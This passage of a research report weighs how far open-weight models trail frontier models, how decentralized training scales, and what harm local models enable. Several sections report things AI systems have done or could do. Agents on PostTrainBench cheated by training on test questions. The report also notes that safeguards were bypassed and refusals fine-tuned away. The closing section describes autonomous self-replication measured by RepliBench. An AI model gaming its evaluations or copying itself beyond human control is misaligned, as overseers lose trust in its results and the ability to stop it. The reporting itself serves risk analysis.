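That could change quickly, because the largest open-weight models now exceed a trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, gives 1.7 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 4.8 bits per weight, the rate of the compressed Muse Spark Open, DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up about 1 TB, or 32 times the memory of an RTX 5090. In August the extra size seemed to make almost no difference to scores, since the much smaller Qwen 3.8 was one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro on the older version of the index. But if Moonshot publishes the weights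 of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight score would jump from 32 to 46 and the lag between closed and open models would shrink. If that model is at least as big as Moonshot's K2 models, which had a trillion parameters, hardly anyone could run it at home, so the lag there wouldn't shrink.

### Turning 40 points into months

Converting Qwen4's score into a lag requires the date when a frontier model first reached 25. Version 5 only came out in October 2026, and the results Artificial Analysis published with it cover current models, so the date has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

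Epoch's index includes an earlier Alibaba model of the same size and type. Alibaba's hosted version, Qwen 3.5 Flash, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. Each score has an uncertainty range about 10 points wide, and the two ranges overlap by about 7 points. The comparison suggests a lag of about ten months, or somewhat less by Epoch's generous rule.

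The lag looks longer on private benchmarks. If the best open-weight models trail by 8 to 10 months on such tests, Qwen4-35B-A3B must trail by more, because it scores lower than they do on an index made up mostly of private tests. A reasonable estimate is ten months to a little over a year, which would mean a frontier model first reached Qwen4's level between about October 2025 and February 2026.

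Small models may also owe more of their scores to tuning than large models do, a possibility Epoch raised in its 2025 study. Alibaba's own results for Qwen4-35B-A3B loosely fit this. 智东西 reports that the model beats Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 6 of 12 tests, including the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, where it wins 61.8 to 58.7. It loses 16.1 to 27.1 on FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private and whose graders judge whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. But it also loses on GPQA, which is public, so size matters for some tasks whatever the developer tuned for.

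### What share of everyday requests a local model can handle

Most people don't ask for anything near the limit of what AI can do. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, ran more than 20 local models on a million real questions, each a single chat message or reasoning problem with one reply. They found that local models could answer 88.7% of the questions accurately, though the share varied by subject. They also found that coverage of such questions grew from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025.

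A year later the share is presumably higher, since the models of 2026 are much better and such questions have hardly changed. But a single question with a single answer is the easiest case for a small model. The gap is much wider for agents, which have to take many steps. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the new tests in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, gives an agent 70 research tasks and counts a task as complete only if every check succeeds. GPT-6 Astra completes 63% of them. The best open-weight model completes 13%, and most others complete less than 10%.

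A household could use AI offline for nearly all its ordinary tasks today without noticing much difference. The few requests that local models can't handle matter for oversight far out of proportion to their number, because the abilities that worry governments mostly involve difficult tasks.

### The argument that the lag will shrink

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the advantage of the biggest spenders will eventually fade because of diminishing returns. "Meek" models are those that people train or run on a small, fixed budget.

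Developers measure training by its loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token, on average. Lower is better. Experiments have shown that loss falls along a predictable curve as the computation C, in FLOP, goes up. Gundlach and colleagues use this version:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 remains however long the training lasts, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much computation cuts the other term by only 30%.

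Two developers start with $1,000 each. One spends the same amount every year. The fixed budget still buys more each year, because chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better methods make each unit of computation go 2.8 times as far. Together that is a factor of 3.9 a year. The other developer enjoys the same improvements and also raises spending 3.6-fold every year, so its effective computation grows about 14-fold. The gap in loss after t years is:

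gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap starts at zero and grows to about 0.20 after a little more than three years, when the big developer is spending 70 times as much as the small one. After ten years the big developer spends around $340 million, some 340,000 times as much as the small one, yet the gap has fallen to 0.09. Both are close to the floor by then, so the extra spending brings little further improvement.

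Few home users train their own models, so a second version of the argument fits them better. In it, the user has a fixed budget for running a model. The price of a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues assume this lets the user run a model whose effective size grows ninefold each year. Developers normally increase training data along with model size, so a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation to train. On these assumptions, the user catches up much sooner than in the training version and eventually runs the best model there is.

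The conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions, some of which fit home computers badly. Much of the fall in prices comes from data centres sharing each chip among many customers, which doesn't help a person with one machine. Home hardware hasn't been getting 1.4 times better per dollar either, and the RTX 5090 now costs more than three times its launch price. The speed of the convergence also depends on the exponent in the formula. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after nine or ten years instead of three.

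Gundlach and colleagues also found mixed evidence. Scores converged when they compared cheap models with the best ones by price. The gap seemed to be constant or growing when they compared models by number of parameters, which is more relevant to what fits on a gaming card, but the data were too poor for a firm conclusion.

A small gap in loss can often mean a large gap in ability on long tasks. Suppose a large model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a small one 97%. If the task has 50 steps and all of them have to be right, the large model succeeds 61% of the time and the small one 22%. Gundlach and colleagues include a calculation of this kind and find that the more steps a task has, the longer the big developers keep their lead. They are also unsure whether the argument from the loss formula holds once models stop learning mainly from human text. Frontier developers now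 rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and the loss formula sets no floor for that kind of learning. Small differences can also matter in contests, such as when one model attacks a system and another defends it.

### Better methods and distillation

The 2.8 in the formula is an estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the training computation needed for the same ability. Gundlach and colleagues take it from a study by Ho and co-authors of how well language models of different dates predict text. It is at the bottom of the range of estimates, which runs from about 3 to 60 times less computation a year. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reached the highest figure by tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given benchmark score falls.

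A comparison from Epoch AI's data makes the high figures less surprising. OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train and scores 121.8. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released a year later, took 4.3×10^23 FLOP, 49 times less, and scores 119.5. The difference in scores is well within the error margins. But Google trained the small model partly on the predictions of a bigger one, and Gemma's FLOP figure leaves out the bigger model's compute. Estimates like Scher's count such help as progress, while a study of training methods alone would not.

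A rough calculation suggests that more efficient training alone doesn't explain how quickly home models catch up. Suppose a frontier model has a trillion parameters and a developer wants the same ability in a model 30 times smaller. If training data shrinks in proportion to model size, the small model must be trained with 900 times less computation. A 900-fold improvement in training efficiency would take more than six years at 2.8-fold progress a year, or 20 months at 60-fold. Small models have been catching up in about a year, so their developers must be doing something else too, such as training for much longer. According to Epoch AI, recent open-weight models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the standard rule recommends. This makes training less efficient, but it produces a small model that takes little computation to run.

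They also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on written-out reasoning from its own far larger R1. Qwen2.5 had scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's data. The distilled version scored 62% and needed no more memory. A team from Stanford and other institutions got a Qwen model of the same size to 59.6% by training it on only 1,000 worked examples, with reasoning generated by one of Google's models. By May 2025 DeepSeek had brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 61%.

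Distillation is the main reason an ability can move so quickly from a data centre to a laptop. It also keeps laptop models behind, because somebody has to build the large model before a small one can learn from it. A small model can sometimes beat the large one it learned from at a narrow task, but there is no sign of distillation making small models better than frontier models overall.

Algorithmic progress may also help small models less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the improvements made since 2012 in small-scale experiments and could account for only a small part of the total gain. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, above all the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The paper concludes that small models have progressed far more slowly than people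 assumed. If that is right, the *Meek Models* formula is too favorable to small models, because it gives them the same factor of 2.8 as large ones.

### Why the lag may persist or grow

Frontier developers have begun using much more computation to run their models, which is hard to match at home. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 of the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs ten times as much. Claude Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens during the test. A laptop with an M5 Max chip would need about 20 days to generate that many with Qwen4-35B-A3B, even at the best measured speed. A local model with the same skill per token would still do worse than one running in a data centre on any task where thinking longer helps.

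Closed companies also have records of how millions of customers use their models, practice tasks commissioned from experts, and secret methods, none of which a downloader can get from a published benchmark or paper. The *Meek Models* formula assumes that everyone gets better methods at the same time. If companies keep more of their methods private, or stop outsiders from collecting enough outputs for distillation, the lag will grow.

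So far, open-weight models have kept up because a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, choose to publish expensive models, and they can stop doing so. When Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on November 16, it promised open versions of only the small and medium-sized models in the family. If others did the same, home users would still get good small models, but outsiders would have no large open-weight model to distil.

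The measurements conflict on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI saw it shrink in cyber abilities between 2025 and mid-2026. In Epoch's 2025 study, models that fit on a gaming card were also catching up, gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena while the frontier gained 80. But Epoch's general index shows the lag growing from three months to four, and the 17 benchmarks show it growing since early 2025. Overall, the lag seems to have stayed within a year or so for three years and to have lengthened recently.

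### Getting cheaper is not the same as catching up

The cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen4-35B-A3B costs $0.55 per task on its index, about a sixth as much as Qwen 3.8, which came out four months earlier and scores 5 points lower. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task. For people whose needs stay the same, local models improve until they are good enough, and after that the lead of the best models no longer matters to them. An experienced programmer who checks every line, for instance, may already be content with a model that fits on a desktop.

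To catch up with the frontier, local models would have to improve faster than the best models, and they have not done so. With a constant lag of a year, every ability that appears at the frontier reaches home computers a year later, but home computers remain a year behind. If the frontier speeds up, the gap in ability grows even though the lag in months stays the same. The top score on version 5 of the index rose from 58 in October to 65 in November, an increase as large as the gap between Qwen4-35B-A3B and the best open-weight models.

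If a certain level of skill is enough to cause serious harm, the date when a gaming card can run a model with that skill matters most, however far ahead the frontier has moved by then. If the harm depends on beating defenders who use the best models available, the gap between home and frontier models is more important, and a lag gives the defenders time to prepare. At the present lag, abilities that only closed frontier models had in December 2026 will be available on privately owned desktops around the end of 2027.

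## Could a powerful model also be trained on scattered private machines?

If the companies that publish large models stopped doing so, anyone who wanted a new open model would have to train it. Several start-ups hope to train models by pooling computers over the internet, but so far this has worked only on a small scale. The largest completed public run used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier run, and its participants needed data-centre chips.

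### Why training takes so much more than running

Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. The model first predicts the next token, which costs the usual two. The software then works backwards through the layers to find out how to adjust each weight, which costs another four. This gives the standard estimate:

training computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

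Training a large model takes far more computation than using it to answer a question, mostly because training processes more tokens. A chat reply may take a few hundred tokens, while developers train large models on trillions.

If a top gaming card can do 2×10^14 FLOP per second and training keeps it 40% busy, it does about 2.5×10^21 FLOP in a year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of what GPT-4 took, would need 4,000 card-years, or 4,000 cards running for a year. Training Grok 4 would take 200,000 card-years. Even Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model small enough to run on a laptop, took the equivalent of about 170 card-years to train.

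Memory is a problem too. During training, a computer must store each parameter, the latest adjustment to it and running averages of earlier adjustments. With common settings, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with about half a byte to run a 4-bit model. An RTX 5090 can run a model with up to 40 billion parameters, but on its own it can train one with at most two billion.

That is enough for some narrow tasks. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) describes a 905-million-parameter model trained only on records of coding agents at work. It solved 34 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older test built from real software problems. By the formula, one gaming card could train a model of this size on more than a billion tokens a day. But the records have to be produced first, and these presumably came from much larger models.

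### One model on many machines

In a data centre, many chips train copies of the same model on different pieces of text. After each batch, they average their adjustments so the copies stay identical. Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself, so home connections are too slow for it, unlike the fast links inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the data transfers alone would take 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

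Decentralized training makes the exchanges rarer and smaller. Each machine trains its own copy for a while, then sends the others a summary of how its weights have changed. Researchers showed in 2023 that machines can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Developers also compress the updates, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to a few bits.

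The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and the waste grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a third. If that trend held, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. A 10^25 FLOP run would then take 24,000 card-years instead of 4,000.

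Some projects instead split the model, so each machine holds only a few layers. Gaming cards can then help train a model that none of them could hold alone. But the machines have to pass data to one another for every batch, so this method relies even more on compression.

Large companies also train across several sites, but they own the sites and can connect them with dedicated fibre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls any run with one coordinator "distributed" and uses "decentralised" only for runs where a community supplies the machines and nobody is in charge. It found that no fully decentralised run, by this definition, had taken place by mid-2025.

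### Covenant-72B

The largest completed public training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8×10^23 FLOP.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Each round had 20 minutes of training followed by about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. A program checked whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions and chose up to 20 updates to include in each round. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger that cryptocurrencies use.

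"Suitable hardware" meant a small server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, not consumer hardware, because every participant had to hold and train a full copy of the model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rent for such a machine at about $50 an hour and writes that "almost no one can join". Cruz works on a competing project, but the price alone supports the point. The length of the rounds and the amount of text in each suggest that the training took roughly 80 days. Renting 17 of these machines for that long would cost about $1.6 million.

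Covenant-72B was about as good as LLaMA-2-70B, a large open model that Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 did better on two tests of everyday reasoning, 84.3% to 80.6% on HellaSwag and 80.4% to 75.9% on WinoGrande. Meta used about 1.7 times as much computation, so training over the internet doesn't seem to have been very wasteful. But the two models learned from different data, and Covenant AI had almost three more years of published research to draw on.

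Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, estimates in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have passed 10^26 FLOP, at least 200 times Covenant-72B's total, by the start of 2027.

Open projects have also trained at a larger scale. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model, whose developers publish its code and full design, finished training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. It uses 23 billion parameters per token, so training took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant's total.

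### Attempts since March 2026

Nobody appears to have completed a larger run over the internet since Covenant-72B, although some projects have worked with models with more parameters. Cruz's Orion-100B has 100 billion, but its developers stopped training because of the cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, having used about one seven-hundredth of the computation that Covenant's run did. Victor mentions a demonstration in *Bittensor This Week* with 176 billion parameters on four machines.

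Covenant AI has since left the network where it trained its model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the project's successor, Teutonic, planned a trillion-parameter model. The model Teutonic has released, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has ten billion parameters.

A smaller run is more relevant to private machines. For 40 days, 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that they divided the model into seven parts and gave each computer only one, so no contributor ever had the whole model. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The model learned nearly as well as one trained in the ordinary way, and the system was 63% as efficient as a set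 of H100s in one place.

Avraham and colleagues' speed figures imply that the cards used about 22% of their capacity for useful training, not the 40% assumed above. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7,200 card-years. Training Pluralis-8B took 2.6×10^22 FLOP, one eighteenth of Covenant's total.

The table shows how many years each of these runs would take on a single gaming card, still assuming 40% use. INTELLECT-1 is a 2024 model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet with up to 112 H100s.

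| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Card-years |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6×10^22 | 10 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6×10^22 | 24 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 | 190 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 8,400 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 200,000 |

### How large such runs could become

Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020 from a tiny base, or about 20-fold a year, while the computation used in frontier runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up around mid-2031.

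Epoch AI doubts that the projects can find enough chips to keep this up. It expects much larger runs to be technically possible, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of saving bandwidth. To judge how much computing power the projects might gather, it looked at two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold over several years, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

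Even the lower figure may be optimistic, because it assumes that every machine works at full speed. At 22% of full speed, as in Pluralis-8B, the total would be under 5×10^24. Folding@home's protein simulations also split easily into separate jobs, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying its numbers directly to AI. Bitcoin attracted billions of dollars because the machines' owners earn money from them. Decentralized AI projects are trying to offer similar rewards, but they have not yet produced a model that many people would pay for.

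Growth has also fallen short of the trend in the nine months since Covenant-72B. At 20-fold a year, the record should have risen about ninefold, but it hasn't risen at all. With so few projects, a single new run could change that.

The later stages of training may be easier to spread across scattered machines. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is running the model to produce many attempts at a task, which machines can do separately with little communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to the scattered machines. Even if the method works well, it has to start from a model that has already been trained.

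### What it would mean for oversight

Kryś and colleagues worry about decentralized training even if it never reaches the frontier. It could spread capable models to more people, particularly if the companies that now publish weights stop. It could also produce models that nobody can shut down. Running an open-weight model for many users still takes a data centre, where a government can intervene, but a decentralized network might train and run a model without a central operator.

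Current projects still depend on centrally run components. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare, and a computer could join the Pluralis-8B run only through the organisers' gatekeeper program. A government that wanted to stop either run would have known whom to contact. But Kryś and colleagues note that removing all such components is a declared goal of the field.

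Another concern is "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a large run into pieces that each look too small to regulate. Cloud companies would have trouble noticing this unless they shared information about their customers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found in a simulation that well-funded developers could exceed existing regulatory thresholds without any single large site. Such a project would need a great many data-centre chips and a large budget, so some companies and governments could manage it but hobbyists could not.

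Some legal duties begin at a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about 21 times Covenant's total. At 20-fold growth a year, decentralized runs would reach it in about a year, long before they caught up with the best models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, warns that authorities could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. That timescale is more worrying than Epoch AI's but compatible with it, because Epoch AI's forecast covers only the years to 2030 and leaves out runs by large companies.

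Kryś and colleagues don't think any of this makes computing power less important. Training over slower links lets a developer spread its chips out but doesn't change how many it needs, so export controls on chips would still have an effect. The largest companies can also adopt any technique decentralized projects invent. Kryś and colleagues see benefits too, since hospitals or companies could help train a model without handing over their private data, and models that belong to many people might limit the power of a few firms.

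### What a home user can train

Fine-tuning takes so little computation that it does fit on home machines. In a typical case, described by Razzaq (2026) in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*, the company Nous Research trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on another 52.8 million tokens. By the formula, this training took about 8.6×10^18 FLOP, equivalent to about 30 hours on one gaming card. On a set of 803 prompts, the share of answers classed as propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%.

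Memory is again the main limit. Training Qwen 3.8 at 16 bytes per parameter would take 432 GB, far more than any gaming card has. Home users usually compress the original weights, keep them fixed, and train a small set of extra weights alongside them. A model of this size can then fit on one large card if the training texts are short.

A small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour because the model already has most of the skills it needs. Fine-tuning can teach it a format, a tone or a specialised task, or remove its refusals. It can also bring out abilities the model rarely shows by default. For example, training on a thousand worked examples of reasoning sharply improved a Qwen model's score on science questions.

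PostTrainBench, a test that Clark describes, measures how much AI agents can improve small models that have not yet learned to follow instructions, given ten hours on one H100. A gaming card would need about two days for the same computation. The best agent in March 2026 raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own fine-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. The best agent six months earlier had reached only 9.9%, so home users may soon be able to leave much of the expert work to an AI agent. Some agents also cheated, for instance by training on the test questions, so anyone relying on an agent has to check that the improvement is real.

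Broad knowledge is much harder to add. Covenant AI fine-tuned its model on 14.8 billion tokens, 280 times as many as Nous Research used, and its MMLU score only rose from 67.1% to 67.4%. The two tests were set up slightly differently, so the gain may not be real. A fine-tuned model can match a much larger one on a narrow task if its owner has good examples to train on. On long, unfamiliar tasks, it is still limited by its original training, which took months in somebody else's data centre.

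## What harm could come from a capable model on private hardware?

Running a model at home removes the provider, which could otherwise refuse a request, report it or close the account. It doesn't supply the other things a harmful act needs, such as a laboratory or a bank account to receive stolen money. The danger that local models add therefore varies a great deal by type of harm.

Providers find misuse in their own logs and publish some of it, but misuse on private hardware becomes known only if police seize the computer or the results turn up elsewhere. Most known cases would therefore involve providers' models even if local misuse were common.

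### What a harmful campaign costs to run

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) argues that models small enough for consumer hardware already pose serious risks, and that rules based on computing power miss them. Puri, who works at the American research organisation RAND, supports the argument with a survey of models and simulated campaigns.

The survey covers more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face. Each model's score is its average on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Puri picked five score levels, from 30% to 50%. For each level and date, Puri took the models that had passed that level and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes, so a quarter of them were that size or smaller. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

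The tenfold figure is approximate. Puri gives it as "more than 10X" in one place and "as much as 10X" in another, and warns that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The figure also depends on which models people submit, since many small ones would lower the percentile. The data are fairly old too. The best score on the leaderboard was 52%, and the newest Llama models in the survey date from late 2024.

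Puri simulated real campaigns to estimate how much computing power a person would need to repeat them with AI. The table shows how much material each simulation had to produce.

| Campaign | Real case behind it | Output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Ubiquiti, 2015, over $46 million lost | 2,500–25,000 messages | 15–30 days |
| Political posts by bots | "Brexit botnet", about 65,000 tweets from 13,000 accounts | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
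| Fake nude images | DeepNude, a 2019 app | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Phone fraud in a cloned voice | Scams reported in 2023 | One short spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |

Puri ran image, speech and language models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured the arithmetic and memory traffic each task needed. The simulations combined these measurements at random, assuming language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. To allow for anything left out, Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten and divided the lower ones by ten. Even so, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for even the highest estimates.

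A simple calculation supports the result for text. The largest bot campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. A laptop with an M5 Max chip can generate about 14 million tokens a day with Qwen4-35B-A3B, so it could write all the posts for the two-week campaign in less than a day. Legitimate work often needs far more computation. According to Puri, the computation used in one biology experiment, which predicted the structures of 559 proteins, could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

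None of this shows that the campaigns would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry them out. The email simulation assumes the attacker already has access to the company accounts the fraud requires, and the bot campaign needs thousands of accounts that the platform doesn't remove. People also ran the original email and bot campaigns before modern language models existed, so writing the messages can't have been the main obstacle. A local model makes writing them cheaper and lets people produce them in languages they don't speak.

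There is better evidence that small models can produce convincing material. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that were more persuasive than a human control group's and as persuasive as those of many larger models. In other studies, people recognised fake faces and synthetic speech only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments tested whether people believe a single message, image or recording, which is only one part of a fraud or a propaganda campaign.

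### Sexual abuse imagery of children

The best-documented harm from offline models is sexual abuse imagery of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that in 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The most severe legal category accounted for 65% of the AI videos, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

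The shift from images to video was much larger than the growth in the total. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 images and videos over 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 for 2024. The total therefore rose by about 15% in 2025, while the number of still images fell by about a third. IWF's analysts have seen offenders start using the open video models released in 2025. IWF says its counts also depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports.

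Offenders prefer to work offline. IWF calls open models offenders' "tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own machine with no moderation. Its analysts have seen forum members advise against cloud services, which could link the activity to a person, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. In December 2025, one dark-web forum offered 202 custom models, some of which reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. One victim IWF has followed is now in her twenties, and offenders have built models from images of her abuse as a child.

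American figures are much larger but harder to interpret. In *The Work Never Stops* (2026), the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting line, says it received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 that linked generative AI to child sexual exploitation. But 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford University, none of the Amazon reports from the first half of the year involved AI-generated images. They concerned known images of real victims, which Amazon had found while scanning training data for its AI models.

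Just over 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports involved people generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery, and another 30,000 involved attempts to generate it. Such reports depend heavily on what online platforms can detect, so they provide little information about people who work offline. NCMEC also counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated imagery identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

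With a local model, an offender can make new sexual abuse images of a chosen child without any company seeing the request. Search engines and well-run online services don't allow this. Some online services do contribute to the problem, though. In 2025 IWF found companion chatbot sites that generated criminal images, which members of the public had reached through advertisements on mainstream social media. Nobody knows what share of the material comes from home computers, and IWF believes that much of it is outside its view.

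### Fraud and malicious software

AI has probably made some kinds of fraud faster, but investigators rarely say which models the criminals used. The FBI put 2023 losses from fraudulent business emails at $2.9 billion, which includes fraud committed without AI. Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children noticed in late 2023 that the blackmail of children, which had previously lasted days or even years, was getting much faster. The report doesn't show whether the blackmailers used local models.

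The DeepNude app made fake nude images from photographs of clothed people, using a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. According to Puri, people downloaded it over 95,000 times in its first week, and copies remained available after its original page closed.

A local model adds less for written scams. A request for a fraudulent email can look just like a request for an ordinary one, so providers often have no reason to refuse it. Providers can still notice patterns across thousands of messages and close the account, so large operations have more reason to use a local model than someone who sends a few emails.

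In *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reports on a study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys that found thousands of internet-connected servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls. Hundreds of these models had their safeguards removed. The researchers warned that criminals could take over such machines to produce spam, scams or disinformation. This is evidence that criminals have an opportunity, since removing a safeguard is not itself a crime. The study also covers only machines that outsiders can reach over the internet, so it leaves out models running on offline laptops.

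Malicious software can also use a local model. In August 2025 the security company ESET discovered a program called PromptLock that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write parts of an attack. It turned out to be a proof of concept by researchers at New York University, not a criminal attack.

A local model's main advantage to an attacker is that no company can cut it off. ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance. People who are blocked can switch to a model on their own hardware, but it will be about a year behind the one they were using. This gap matters less against a small business with outdated software than against an organisation that uses the latest models to find and fix its own flaws.

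### Biological knowledge

The fear is that AI could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. In 2024 NTIA wrote that open weights "could potentially" increase this risk because more people can get them. Experiments now provide some evidence about part of this risk.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for an experiment with viruses, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher for people with the model, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in success rates would be smaller than 4.7 times. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that 54% of the model group did, which is 2.7 times the rate.

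In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model have also completed difficult laboratory tasks. These results suggest that AI gives beginners help that a search engine does not. Completing such tasks is still far short of building a weapon, which would also require dangerous materials, equipment and a lot of practical work.

The frontier models in these studies had come out by October 2025. Models that run on home computers lag the frontier by ten months to a little over a year, so they should be reaching the same general level about now. They may be further behind in biology, because small models hold fewer facts and can't look them up offline.

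Running a model locally probably removes more protection in biology than in fraud, because providers guard against biological misuse more carefully. AISI needed ten minutes of expert work to get past one company's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a system released six months later. Open-weight models haven't improved in the same way, because users can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off any other safeguard.

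Providers catch some misuse. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The scientists chose a service whose owner could watch them, perhaps because it was better than anything they could run themselves. If they had used a local model, Anthropic could not have seen what they did with it.

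### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system might also cause harm without a person directing each step, for example through autonomous replication, in which it copies itself to new machines and keeps itself running without human help. It needs both the ability to do this and a reason to try, which could come from a person's instructions or its own goals. Nearly all the tests measure ability.

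AISI built a test called RepliBench, which breaks replication into skills: getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying there. On the 11 of 20 task groups that AISI tracked, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and stay in place.

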